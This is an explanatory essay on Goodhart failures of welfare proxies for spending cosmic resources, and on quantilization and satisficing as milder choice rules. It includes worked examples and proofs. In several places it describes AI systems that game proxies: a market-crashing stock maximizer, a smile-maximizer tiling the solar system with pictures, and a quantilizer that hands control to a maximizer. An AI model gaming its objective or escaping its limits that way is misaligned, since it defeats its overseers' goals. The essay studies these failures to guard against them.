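# Quantilization and satisficing as safeguards when cosmic resources are spent on welfare

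## What are cosmic resources, and why would they be spent by a proxy for welfare?

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a spacefaring civilization could reach and use. On many moral views, such a civilization ought to turn a large part of them into welfare, meaning lives that go well for whoever lives them. It would have to choose a plan, which is one complete way of spending the resources. Nobody can directly measure how good a plan is (its true value), so the civilization would have to rank plans by a welfare proxy, a measurable score used in place of true value. The obvious rule is to choose the plan with the highest score, which is dangerous if the score is badly wrong for some plans and nobody knows which. Satisficing (accepting a plan that is good enough) and quantilization (drawing a plan at random from the best part of a trusted set) are milder rules. Both come from outside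 the study of the far future, and nobody seems to have applied quantilization to cosmic resources in print.

### How much is within reach

Distant galaxies are receding from ours at a growing rate, so beyond a certain distance even light sent today would never reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls the sphere inside it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Counting mass as energy, it has around 10⁷⁰ joules of energy.

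Much of this may be unusable. About 69 percent of the energy is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the universe's accelerating expansion, and Ord leaves open whether anyone could extract it. Dark matter and plasma spread thinly between the galaxies make up 98 percent of the matter. Stars will radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, though a civilization that dropped matter into black holes could turn 5.7 percent of it into light. Ord presents his totals as upper bounds and thinks it very unclear whether a civilization could come close to them.

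Slower travel cuts the figure further. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships that averaged 10 percent of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that self-copying probes that coast after launch could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. Their counts are lower than Ord's partly because coasting probes lose speed as space expands, and partly because the counts include only bright galaxies. Collectors around the Sun would power the launches, and the most energy-intensive of these programs would need about six hours of the Sun's output for a 30-gram payload, or 11,400 years' worth for a 500-ton payload.

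These numbers assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy keeps a constant density. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent measurements that appear to depart from that model when combined with other data, although systematic errors could be responsible. If the expansion of space turned out not to accelerate, Ord's limits might not hold at all.

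Ord finds that each year of delay shrinks the affectable universe by about one part in 5 billion. A year spent choosing a plan is therefore worthwhile if it improves what the civilization does in each galaxy by at least that proportion. A million years of deliberation would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, so even a small improvement in the plan would justify a long wait.

### Why much of it might go to digital minds

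A digital mind is a mind running on computer hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such minds could get far more welfare from the same resources than humans can. They call a being with this ability a super-beneficiary and list nine ways one might come about.

Some of the nine concern cost. Software copies quickly, and a digital mind needs no housing or food. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer clocks also run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. The hardware cost at first rises roughly in proportion to the speed.

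Other routes concern how good the experiences are. Evolution limited human pleasure through hunger, boredom and tolerance. It may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal in a fire can lose all its future offspring in moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. A designer of minds would not have to copy either feature. The remaining routes depend more on what welfare is. Minds could have preferences that are very strong or very easy to satisfy, friendships and achievements beyond the human range, or a more efficient size.

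Because the routes are so varied, Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that at least one would work. All of them depend on the premise that a computer can have welfare. They assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious, but note that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. If the premise is true, the same resources could support far more digital minds than biological humans. According to a page on the EA Forum, Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars could sustain around 10³⁵ biological humans or around 10⁵⁸ digital human minds.

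A simple utilitarian would give all resources to the super-beneficiaries once they existed, leaving none for humans. In response, Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 percent as good as giving humans everything.

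The 99.99 percent figure follows by arithmetic if welfare rises in proportion to resources, but the 90 percent figure is a judgment made without a calculation. Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies makes that judgment easier to believe, because 0.01 percent of them is still 2 million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom do not do this multiplication themselves.

### Why a compromise would leave a share for welfare

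People might not agree to a split even if it would suit nearly all of them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes how they could reach agreement through trade between people with different moral views. Suppose most people have common-sense values and would be content with a flourishing Milky Way, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other accessible galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority's view is bounded (past some point, more resources add little value), while the utilitarians' is linear (value grows in proportion to resources).

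Growing wealth might have the same effect. People satisfy their desires for their own comfort fairly quickly, so a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good might spend most of their fortune on it.

Present behavior gives this second argument little support. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income. A limitless desire also need not be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines to themselves.

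Trade has its own limits. Two groups that both want as much matter as possible, for incompatible purposes, have little to offer each other. A ruthless group could extort resources by threatening to create whatever another group most abhors. And if a few people hold all the power, those who care about total welfare may have no say. So we can reasonably expect a large share to go to welfare only if power is spread widely, threats are under control and few rivals want the distant galaxies for something else. The size of the share matters less for what follows, since its holders would face the same difficulty with one galaxy as with a billion.

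### Why that share needs a proxy

Whoever spends these resources would not know how much welfare a given plan produces. People judge the welfare of humans and familiar animals from behavior, speech and shared biology. A designed mind might have none of that biology, and its designers could make it behave in any way they liked.

Shiller ran into a modest version of this problem when he tried to forecast how many digital minds there will be by 2050. He could not count the systems that really have welfare, so he counted those with observable traits that make them natural candidates for moral concern: stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to navigate an environment and to learn and grow. He scores each trait from 1 to 3, squares the total and divides by 225, so a system with 15 points gets 100 percent, one with 10 gets 44 percent and one with 7 gets 22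 percent. He squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce one another, which is reasonable, though the choice doesn't follow from any measurement. Shiller does not present the result as a measure of welfare, and he points out that it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients than which ones are.

Better instruments would not settle the matter, because people also disagree about what to measure. Pummer (2017) explains that hedonists think only pleasure is good for individuals in itself, while pluralists think several things are. Others identify welfare with satisfied preferences. Shiller gives the example of digital minds that have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. Two observers could agree on every fact about a future full of such minds and still disagree about whether it contained any welfare.

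These theories of welfare rarely conflict in everyday life. Health, for example, is good for a person under nearly all of them. Forethought argues that they would conflict under strong optimization. A life designed to maximize pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who values satisfied preferences would consider a poor life. Even two hedonists would have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which experiences are best.

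Whoever spends the resources must nonetheless use some score. Three candidates follow from the three theories.

One proxy for welfare is pleasure per joule, which comes from Carl Shulman's 2012 post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. Shulman called computing hardware hedonium if it is arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium if it is arranged to produce the most pain. (The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry applies the word to all the universe's resources, arranged for the same end.) A hedonist could approximate the value of a colonized galaxy as the expected amount of hedonium times its pleasure per joule, minus the expected amount of dolorium times its pain per joule. If pluralists are right that pleasure is not the only good, this formula leaves out the others. Knutsson objects that a comparison per joule ignores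 the cost and difficulty of making the hardware, which might be lower for pain than for pleasure.

Counting **satisfied preferences** avoids the question of consciousness, because one can attribute preferences to a system from its behavior. But the count doesn't reflect whether a preference is worth having. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Perfectly satisfying trillions of such minds would take almost no resources. A planner could count only preferences that are reasonable, or that the mind itself endorses, but Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could probably meet such conditions with few resources too. Weighting preferences by strength is also difficult, because an agent's choices alone don't reveal how strong its preferences are compared with another agent's. In the standard theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a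 positive constant changes none of its choices.

**A weighted list of goods.** A planner might score knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure separately and add them up with weights. Any good the planner forgot would have no weight, so a plan could sacrifice all of it for a slight gain elsewhere. The goods on the list are also hard to score. Shulman and Bostrom speculate that friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which a designer could reassemble in the most efficient form. It is unclear whether the result would be friendship or only something with the same score.

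The best size for a mind is an open question on all three proxies. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the best plan is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. A short calculation, which they do not give, shows how abruptly the answer changes. Suppose a mind that uses *s* units of resources has welfare *s*ᵃ. Then *R* units support *R*/*s* such minds, with a total welfare of *R* × *s*ᵃ⁻¹. This total is highest for the smallest possible minds if *a* is 0.99, and for the largest if *a* is 1.01. Nobody knows the value of *a*, and a slight error in it could put all the resources into minds of the wrong size. Maximizing a proxy also tends to select minds very unlike any that people have known, for which a proxy that worked for ordinary lives may fail (extremal Goodhart).

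### Three rules for choosing a plan

A maximizer takes the plan with the highest proxy score. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of plans that the choosers regard as acceptably safe before any selection, ranks them by the proxy, and draws at random from the top fraction *q*.

Suppose there are ten plans, equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy scores of 10, 20, 30, up to 100. The maximizer picks the plan that scores 100. A satisficer with a threshold of 65 accepts the plans that score 70, 80, 90 or 100, and the rule does not specify which one it picks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.3 picks one of the top three plans with equal probability.

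If every score is accurate, the maximizer gets 100 and the quantilizer averages 90. Now suppose the top plan fills the galaxies with hedonium but the hardware feels nothing, so the plan is worth zero, while the other nine scores are right. The maximizer gets zero. The quantilizer gets zero one time in three and averages about 57. The satisficer gets at least 70 unless it accepts the hedonium plan.

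## How can maximizing a welfare proxy go wrong?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law, and usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

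### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

In the regressional kind of failure, the proxy equals true value plus random error. A plan with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a positive error, so its true value tends to be lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the amount of damage depends on how common very large errors are.

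Causal failure occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher can alter students' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, a planner who scored minds by how happy they claim to be could build minds that claim to be blissful regardless of what they feel.

Adversarial failure happens when people with different goals exploit the proxy. According to a story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A civilization that gave galaxies to whoever ran the happiest minds would give people a similar reason to make minds look happy.

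The extremal kind matters most for cosmic plans. A planner learns from ordinary cases how the proxy relates to true value, then picks a plan with an extreme score, where the relation may no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this failure.

Maximizing a welfare proxy can go wrong because the planner's model is too simple. Suppose the true value of some quantity *x* is *x* − *x*²/100, and the planner has only seen values of *x* between 0 and 1. In that range, *x* is within about 1 percent of the true value, so the planner uses it as a proxy. At *x* = 100, the proxy score is 100, but the true value is zero.

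In the other version, the relation itself changes. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a formula that is right at low altitude fails higher up. Instruments can have the same problem. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.

Both versions could apply to welfare. Human evidence about pleasure covers only the intensities that human brains can reach, and nobody knows whether a pleasure a thousand times as intense would be a thousand times as good. Behavior may not indicate pleasure at all in designed minds.

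### What happens to goods that the proxy leaves out

An unfamiliar plan isn't necessarily bad, but there is reason to expect a bad one if the proxy leaves out something good, because the missing good competes for resources with whatever the proxy measures.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) illustrates this with two goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*. Neither good can fall below zero, and the available resources allow any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a good takes twice the resources of the unit before. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, with a true value of about 6.64.

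Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the planner maximizes happiness alone. The planner ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, the planner has lowered its true value from 6 to about 4.25.

Neth does not follow the decline step by step, but it is easy to calculate. Suppose the planner first uses up the spare resources and then starts to give up beauty:

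| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Maximizing the proxy helps at first. The trades then get steadily worse, and the last unit of beauty buys only 0.08 units of happiness.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the general result behind this example. In the paper's model, true value depends on several goods, each good has a lowest possible level, and more of any good takes more resources. The proxy covers only some of the goods. If maximizing the proxy leads to a stable end point, every good the proxy leaves out is at its lowest level there.

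To prove this, suppose some beauty remained at the end point. The planner could remove a little of it without changing the score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on happiness. The score was therefore not at its maximum, so this was not the end point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and users have limited attention to divide among these four goals. If the designers optimize for any two of them, true value eventually falls below its starting level.

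As Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that measures something other than true value. True value might depend only on *x*, while the planner uses a proxy that depends only on *y* because the two have been seen to go together. Neth does not apply this to digital minds, but the application is worrying. Suppose *x* is felt pleasure and *y* is the outward signs of pleasure. If feeling takes any resources beyond those that produce the signs, a planner who maximizes the signs will end up with as little feeling as possible. If the right kind of computation produces feeling without extra resources, the theorem does not apply and there may still be pleasure. Which of these is true depends on what consciousness is, which nobody knows.

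### When the loss outweighs the gain

Maximizing a proxy can make the world better overall even if it eliminates every good the proxy omits. If the world in Neth's example starts with 2 units of each good, its true value is 4, and maximizing happiness raises that value to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified a condition under which maximizing an incomplete proxy is sure to be harmful. For every level of true value, the set of states that reach at least that level and are feasible with the available resources must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. If this condition holds and some omitted good can fall far enough, maximizing the proxy can push true value below any given level.

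Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the happiness and beauty example, where a planner who starts with 2 units of each does some good, since beauty cannot fall below zero and this floor limits the damage. It is too strong because it rules out every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. On such a theory, all affordable states are above some very low value, and the set of all affordable states goes on forever because compactness is assessed without floors like the one on beauty. Yet the same failure can occur on those theories. If the true values in the example were converted to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing their order, maximizing happiness would still make a world that started at (3, 3) worse.

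Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some good the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present state. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave the world worse than it was. It holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2). Unlike compactness, it requires only that one can rank states, without any precise measure of how much better one is than another.

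Actual Balance seems plausible for Earth, where people already have friendship, beauty and knowledge to lose, but less plausible for distant galaxies. In a lifeless galaxy, most of the goods the proxy omits are already at their minimum, so a narrow plan may be better than leaving the galaxy empty. For unused resources, it is more important to compare a plan with the best plan than with leaving the resources unused.

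Neth calls the shortfall from the best possible state ideal proxy loss, and the shortfall from the starting state actual proxy loss. For a planner who starts at (3, 3), the ideal loss is about 2.40 and the actual loss is about 1.75. An ideal loss requires only a weaker condition, Minimal Balance, which holds if every best state has more than the minimum of some omitted good. A pluralist about welfare would accept Minimal Balance for a proxy that measures only pleasure, whereas a hedonist would say that such a proxy omits nothing.

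These results describe where maximizing eventually leads but not how quickly it gets there. Neth advises stopping optimization when things start to get worse, although he admits that the decline can be hard to notice.

### Why a complete and well-tested proxy can still fail

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the missing goods to the proxy may not solve the problem, because the proxy could still trade the goods off at the wrong rates.

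Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant. Its goals are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. A plan is efficient if no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. They prove that for every efficient plan, including one that gives up customer satisfaction completely, there is a proxy that increases with both goals and ranks that plan first.

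The result can therefore be as bad as the worst efficient plan. But a proxy that includes every good provides some protection, because the result can be the worst of all possible plans only if the set of possibilities has an unusual shape.

In many cases, wrong weights do little harm. Suppose a planner in Neth's example counts happiness three times as heavily as beauty. By my calculation from Neth's formula, the planner would choose about 3.91 units of happiness and 2.32 of beauty, for a true value of 6.23, or 94 percent of the maximum. The planner would choose no beauty only if they counted happiness at least 19 times as heavily.

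Cross and colleagues' other main result concerns proxies that are almost always right. They begin with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches, and one of the four possible settings causes a crash. A proxy gives the correct value for the three safe settings but scores the crash as perfect. Although the proxy is right about three-quarters of the settings, a maximizer that uses it will crash the trains.

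More realistic worlds have a continuous range of possible states. Suppose researchers accept a proxy only if, in a randomly drawn state, it is very unlikely to be off by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level as optimization gets stronger without limit. They prove that some catastrophic proxy will pass the test however small the tolerance and the permitted chance of error are, as long as neither is zero.

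To construct such a proxy, they start with the true value function and find the worst state. They then add a thin spike there, so that the worst state gets the highest score. Since the spike can be as thin as necessary, the chance that a random sample will land on it can be as small as necessary too. (The full proof makes some further adjustments.)

Testing does not help much. Suppose the spike covers one plan in a million. A test of 10,000 random plans will miss it 99 percent of the time, but a maximizer that can search all the plans will choose a plan in it every time.

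Maximizing would be much safer if planners could rule out spikes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small on tested examples from one known to be small for every feasible plan. If every plan's score is within δ of its true value, the plan with the highest score is at most 2δ worse than the best plan, because its score is at most δ too high and the best plan's score is at most δ too low. But random tests cannot establish that every score is this accurate.

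Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. They describe the proxy in their proof as unnatural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely each proxy is to arise, which their model does not include. They still consider the danger serious enough to recommend research on designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

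The spike in the proof also falls on the worst possible plan, which is unlikely to happen by accident. An accidental error would be more likely to give a high score to a merely pointless plan, which would still be a disaster if all the resources went to it.

### Worthless plans and harmful plans

A failed plan might produce nothing of value, which would be no better than leaving the resources unused. It might also create suffering and make the outcome worse than if the galaxies had been left empty.

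The simplest way to get a worthless result is to fill the universe with things that look like happy minds but feel nothing. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that aims to maximize the number of smiling humans and fills the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. A planner could make the same mistake more subtly by running simulations that have all the outward functions of happy people but no experiences.

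A proxy might also reward a means to welfare as if it were welfare. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can reach a very valuable goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. The designers mistakenly give the agent a twentieth of the goal's reward for each moment it spends in an intermediate state on the way. The agent gets the highest average reward by staying in that intermediate state forever. By analogy, a civilization that gave itself a little credit for collecting energy and building computers might keep doing both indefinitely and never run any minds on the computers.

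It is less clear whether losing a single good would make a plan worthless. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it could. Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* discusses three of his examples: a future that repeats one perfect experience forever because nobody gets bored, a future in which everyone lives in an experience machine, and a flourishing civilization without consciousness. But in Neth's example, losing all beauty leaves 64 percent of the maximum value.

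The disagreement is partly about how goods combine. Neth adds happiness and beauty. If one multiplied them instead, the starting point of 3 units each would be worth 9, the best state about 11, and any state without beauty nothing. Multiplying is plausible for consciousness, since on many views pleasure or friendship without any experience is worth nothing. It is less plausible for novelty. Carlsmith reports that some of his friends would be happy with a universe of repeated bliss.

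The harm from maximizing a proxy depends on how low the goods it omits can go, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes explicit. The amount of beauty can't fall below zero, but a mind's welfare can fall far below it. If the proxy adds up pleasure without subtracting pain, or leaves out some minds, the quantity it omits can therefore become very negative.

Suppose a plan needs a vast number of worker minds to build and maintain the hedonium, but the proxy counts only the hedonium. In Neth's version of the model, a feature of the world can be one person's welfare, so the theorem applies to the workers. The planner would reduce their welfare whenever that freed any resources for more hedonium.

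If every reduction in a good saved resources, as the theorem's proof assumes, the workers would be as miserable as possible. That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because neglecting a mind may save resources, but torturing it usually takes extra effort. We should therefore expect the workers' welfare to fall only until further misery would save nothing. With enough workers, this could still be a terrible outcome.

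Maximizing a proxy could cause suffering more directly if the proxy doesn't distinguish suffering from pleasure. For example, a measure of an experience's intensity might give ecstasy and agony the same high score. If pain and pleasure take the same resources to produce, the resulting universe could be about as bad as the best possible universe is good. It could be even worse if hardware for pain requires fewer resources, as Knutsson suggests it might.

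The difference matters when choosing between rules. In the earlier example of ten plans, the top plan had a score of 100 and a true value of zero. If its minds suffered and its true value were −100, the maximizer would get −100 instead of zero. The quantilizer that chooses among the top three plans would average about 23 instead of 57.

None of these papers estimates which type of failure is more likely. A badly wrong proxy would probably lead to a worthless plan, because most ways of arranging matter don't produce minds. To cause suffering, a proxy must be accurate enough to select for minds but wrong about how they feel. Improving a poor proxy could therefore make a worthless outcome less likely but a harmful one more likely.

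### Do people's own values have the same problem?

People have different values, but the discussion so far has judged the proxy against a single standard of true value. Carlsmith argues that if small errors in a proxy are disastrous, small differences between people's values may be too.

Carlsmith imagines that classical utilitarians reflect on their values and split into two groups with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. Each group might regard the other's ideal universe as worthless. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that moral theories, like theories of welfare, conflict mainly in extreme cases, because people built them to fit the same everyday intuitions. A utilitarian might want to cover the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might want people to sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious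 stone.

People might still disagree about values after long reflection. Carlsmith calls the idea that they would come to agree a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If they would still disagree, a planner could follow their own considered values without error and still be maximizing a faulty proxy by everyone else's standards.

Carlsmith does not claim that human values are this fragile. He says the argument from extremal Goodhart is not airtight, and that its proponents need to explain when and why the link between two sets of values breaks down. He thinks many people, given control of the universe, would do far better than an AI system that filled it with paperclips. He also notes that people who took the argument far enough would distrust even their own future selves, since reading a book can slightly change what someone values.

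The argument seems to work for some small differences but not for others. In Neth's world, giving happiness triple weight loses 6 percent of the potential value, but if value is concentrated in a thin spike, a small error can lose all of it. Two groups of hedonists who disagree slightly about the best mix of pleasures might each find the other's universe nearly as good as their own. If they disagree about which hardware is conscious, each would think the other had wasted its entire universe.

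### How much optimization is dangerous?

Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme will lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but they distinguish it from a prediction that any actual system will cause extinction, because it may never be possible to optimize that hard.

The same distinction applies to welfare. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Cross and colleagues concern what happens in the limit, so at most they support the claim that, for nearly every imperfect proxy, enough optimization would ruin the outcome. They don't support the much stronger claim that a real civilization would optimize its own proxy enough to ruin the outcome.

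Simple models may be unable to settle the second. Kovarik and colleagues argue that a model can't test the argument for extinction if it treats concepts such as happiness as basic ingredients of the world, because much of the difficulty is in specifying those concepts at all. Neth's example treats happiness this way. A model without such simplifications might be too complicated to solve.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that improves on the present state of the world if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

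In practice, it is hard to know where to set the limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. In Neth's example, a planner who starts at (3, 3) and stops at 4 units of happiness has lost nothing. Going on to 4.25 units destroys 29 percent of the true value, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

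## What does quantilization do, and what does it guarantee?

Nobody can tell in advance where the proxy will fail, so quantilization limits how much the search for a high score can raise the chance of a bad plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system tasked with winning money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market because its score counts only the money. A quantilizer's base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer would then favor profitable actions but rarely take one that almost no human would take.

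### How a quantilizer draws a plan

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, a proxy *U* and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the plans by proxy score, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the plans' probabilities under γ, until the total reaches *q*.
3. Discard every plan below that point. If the last plan takes the total past *q*, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
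4. Divide the remaining probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1, and draw one plan at random.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as a formula, where *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan *a*. For every plan above the cut-off, *Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q*. The plan at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and *Q*(*a*) = 0 for the rest. Carey orders plans with equal scores arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among tied plans in proportion to γ. The results below hold either way.

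If *q* is 1, the quantilizer discards nothing and imitates γ. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer, except that it never picks a plan to which γ assigns zero probability.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what happens in between. It concerns a text generator with three possible outputs, but they could just as well be plans. Two ordinary plans each have a probability of 49 percent. One has a proxy score of 0.62 and a true value of 0.9, and the other has a score of 0.48 and a true value of 0.6. The remaining 2 percent belongs to a rare plan that scores 0.64 but has a true value of only 0.4. The paper uses the example to show how maximizing goes wrong and does not consider quantilizers, but the arithmetic is simple:

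| Rule | Chance of the rare plan | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate γ (*q* = 1) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| *q* = 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| *q* = 0.02 (the same as maximizing) | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 does better than either imitating γ or maximizing. With *q* = 0.05 it does worse than imitating γ, even though its average score is higher.

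### How the fraction limits the risk

No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ, because the procedure only lowers a plan's probability (step 3) or divides it by *q* (step 4). In the table, the chance of the rare plan is always 2 percent divided by *q*.

Quantilization limits the expected hidden cost, which is the average amount by which true value falls short of the proxy score. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of plan *a*, and suppose for now that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over all plans. Since *Q*(*a*) is at most γ(*a*)/*q*, that sum is at most the expected hidden cost under γ, divided by *q*. For *q* = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most 10 times that of drawing from γ, and for *q* = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

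The same reasoning applies to the failure region, the set of plans on which the proxy is badly wrong. If a plan drawn from γ has probability ε of being in this region, a plan drawn by the quantilizer has probability at most ε/*q*. For example, if one in a million plans drawn from γ is a failure and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer fails at most one time in 10,000. A maximizer fails every time if the plan with the top score is in the failure region.

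To use this limit, planners need to know how probable the failure region is, but not where it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks an apple at random will probably get a good one without inspecting any. Similarly, planners can trust a class of plans without trusting any particular plan in it.

The actual risk may be far below the limit. If the failures all have low scores, the quantilizer discards them and never fails. If failure has nothing to do with the score, the risk stays at ε. It reaches ε/*q* only when every failure is in the top slice, which might happen if the easiest way to get a high score were to exploit a flaw in the measure.

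The limit is useless if ε is at least *q*. Then ε/*q* is at least 1, and no probability can exceed 1 anyway, so the whole top slice might consist of failures. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 percent needs a base distribution in which much less than 1 percent of plans are failures.

Testing is more useful for a quantilizer than for a maximizer, because random tests do little to protect a maximizer from the thin spikes that Cross and colleagues describe. If testers draw 10,000 plans from γ and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that ε is at most about 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would then have at most a 3 percent chance of failing. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 3 million draws without a failure. The testers would also have to recognize failures, which is hard if the failure is a galaxy of minds that act happy and feel nothing.

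A low chance of failure can still mean a large expected loss. Suppose an ordinary plan is worth 1 and a failure is worth −1,000,000. A one in 10,000 chance of failure then means an expected loss of about 100, which far outweighs the value of success. Planners who fear suffering on that scale need a limit on the expected hidden loss, not just on the chance of failure.

A quantilizer might also hand its decisions to a maximizer. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI answers that handing over control is itself an action, which a quantilizer will avoid if it is very unlikely under γ. By the ε/*q* limit, if one plan in a million under γ would put a maximizer in charge of the galaxies, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks such a plan at most one time in 10,000. But plans for the distant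 future might often let later generations choose their own decision rule, and such plans might not be unlikely under γ.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that no rule gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer if planners know nothing about where the hidden costs are. Carey gives a version of the proof.

Suppose the planners know only that the average hidden cost under γ is at most *k*, and that an opponent who sees which rule they use then assigns a hidden cost to each plan. The opponent wants to do the most damage while keeping the average under γ at *k*, so it puts all the cost on the plan whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor. If γ gives that plan a chance of one in a million and the rule gives it one in 10,000, the opponent can assign it a cost of 1,000,000 × *k* and every other plan a cost of zero. The average cost is then *k* under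 γ but 100 × *k* under the rule.

In general, if the rule multiplies at least one plan's probability by *t*, and none by more than *t*, the worst expected cost is *t* × *k*. The opponent can't raise this by spreading the cost over other plans, because the rule multiplies their probabilities by at most *t*.

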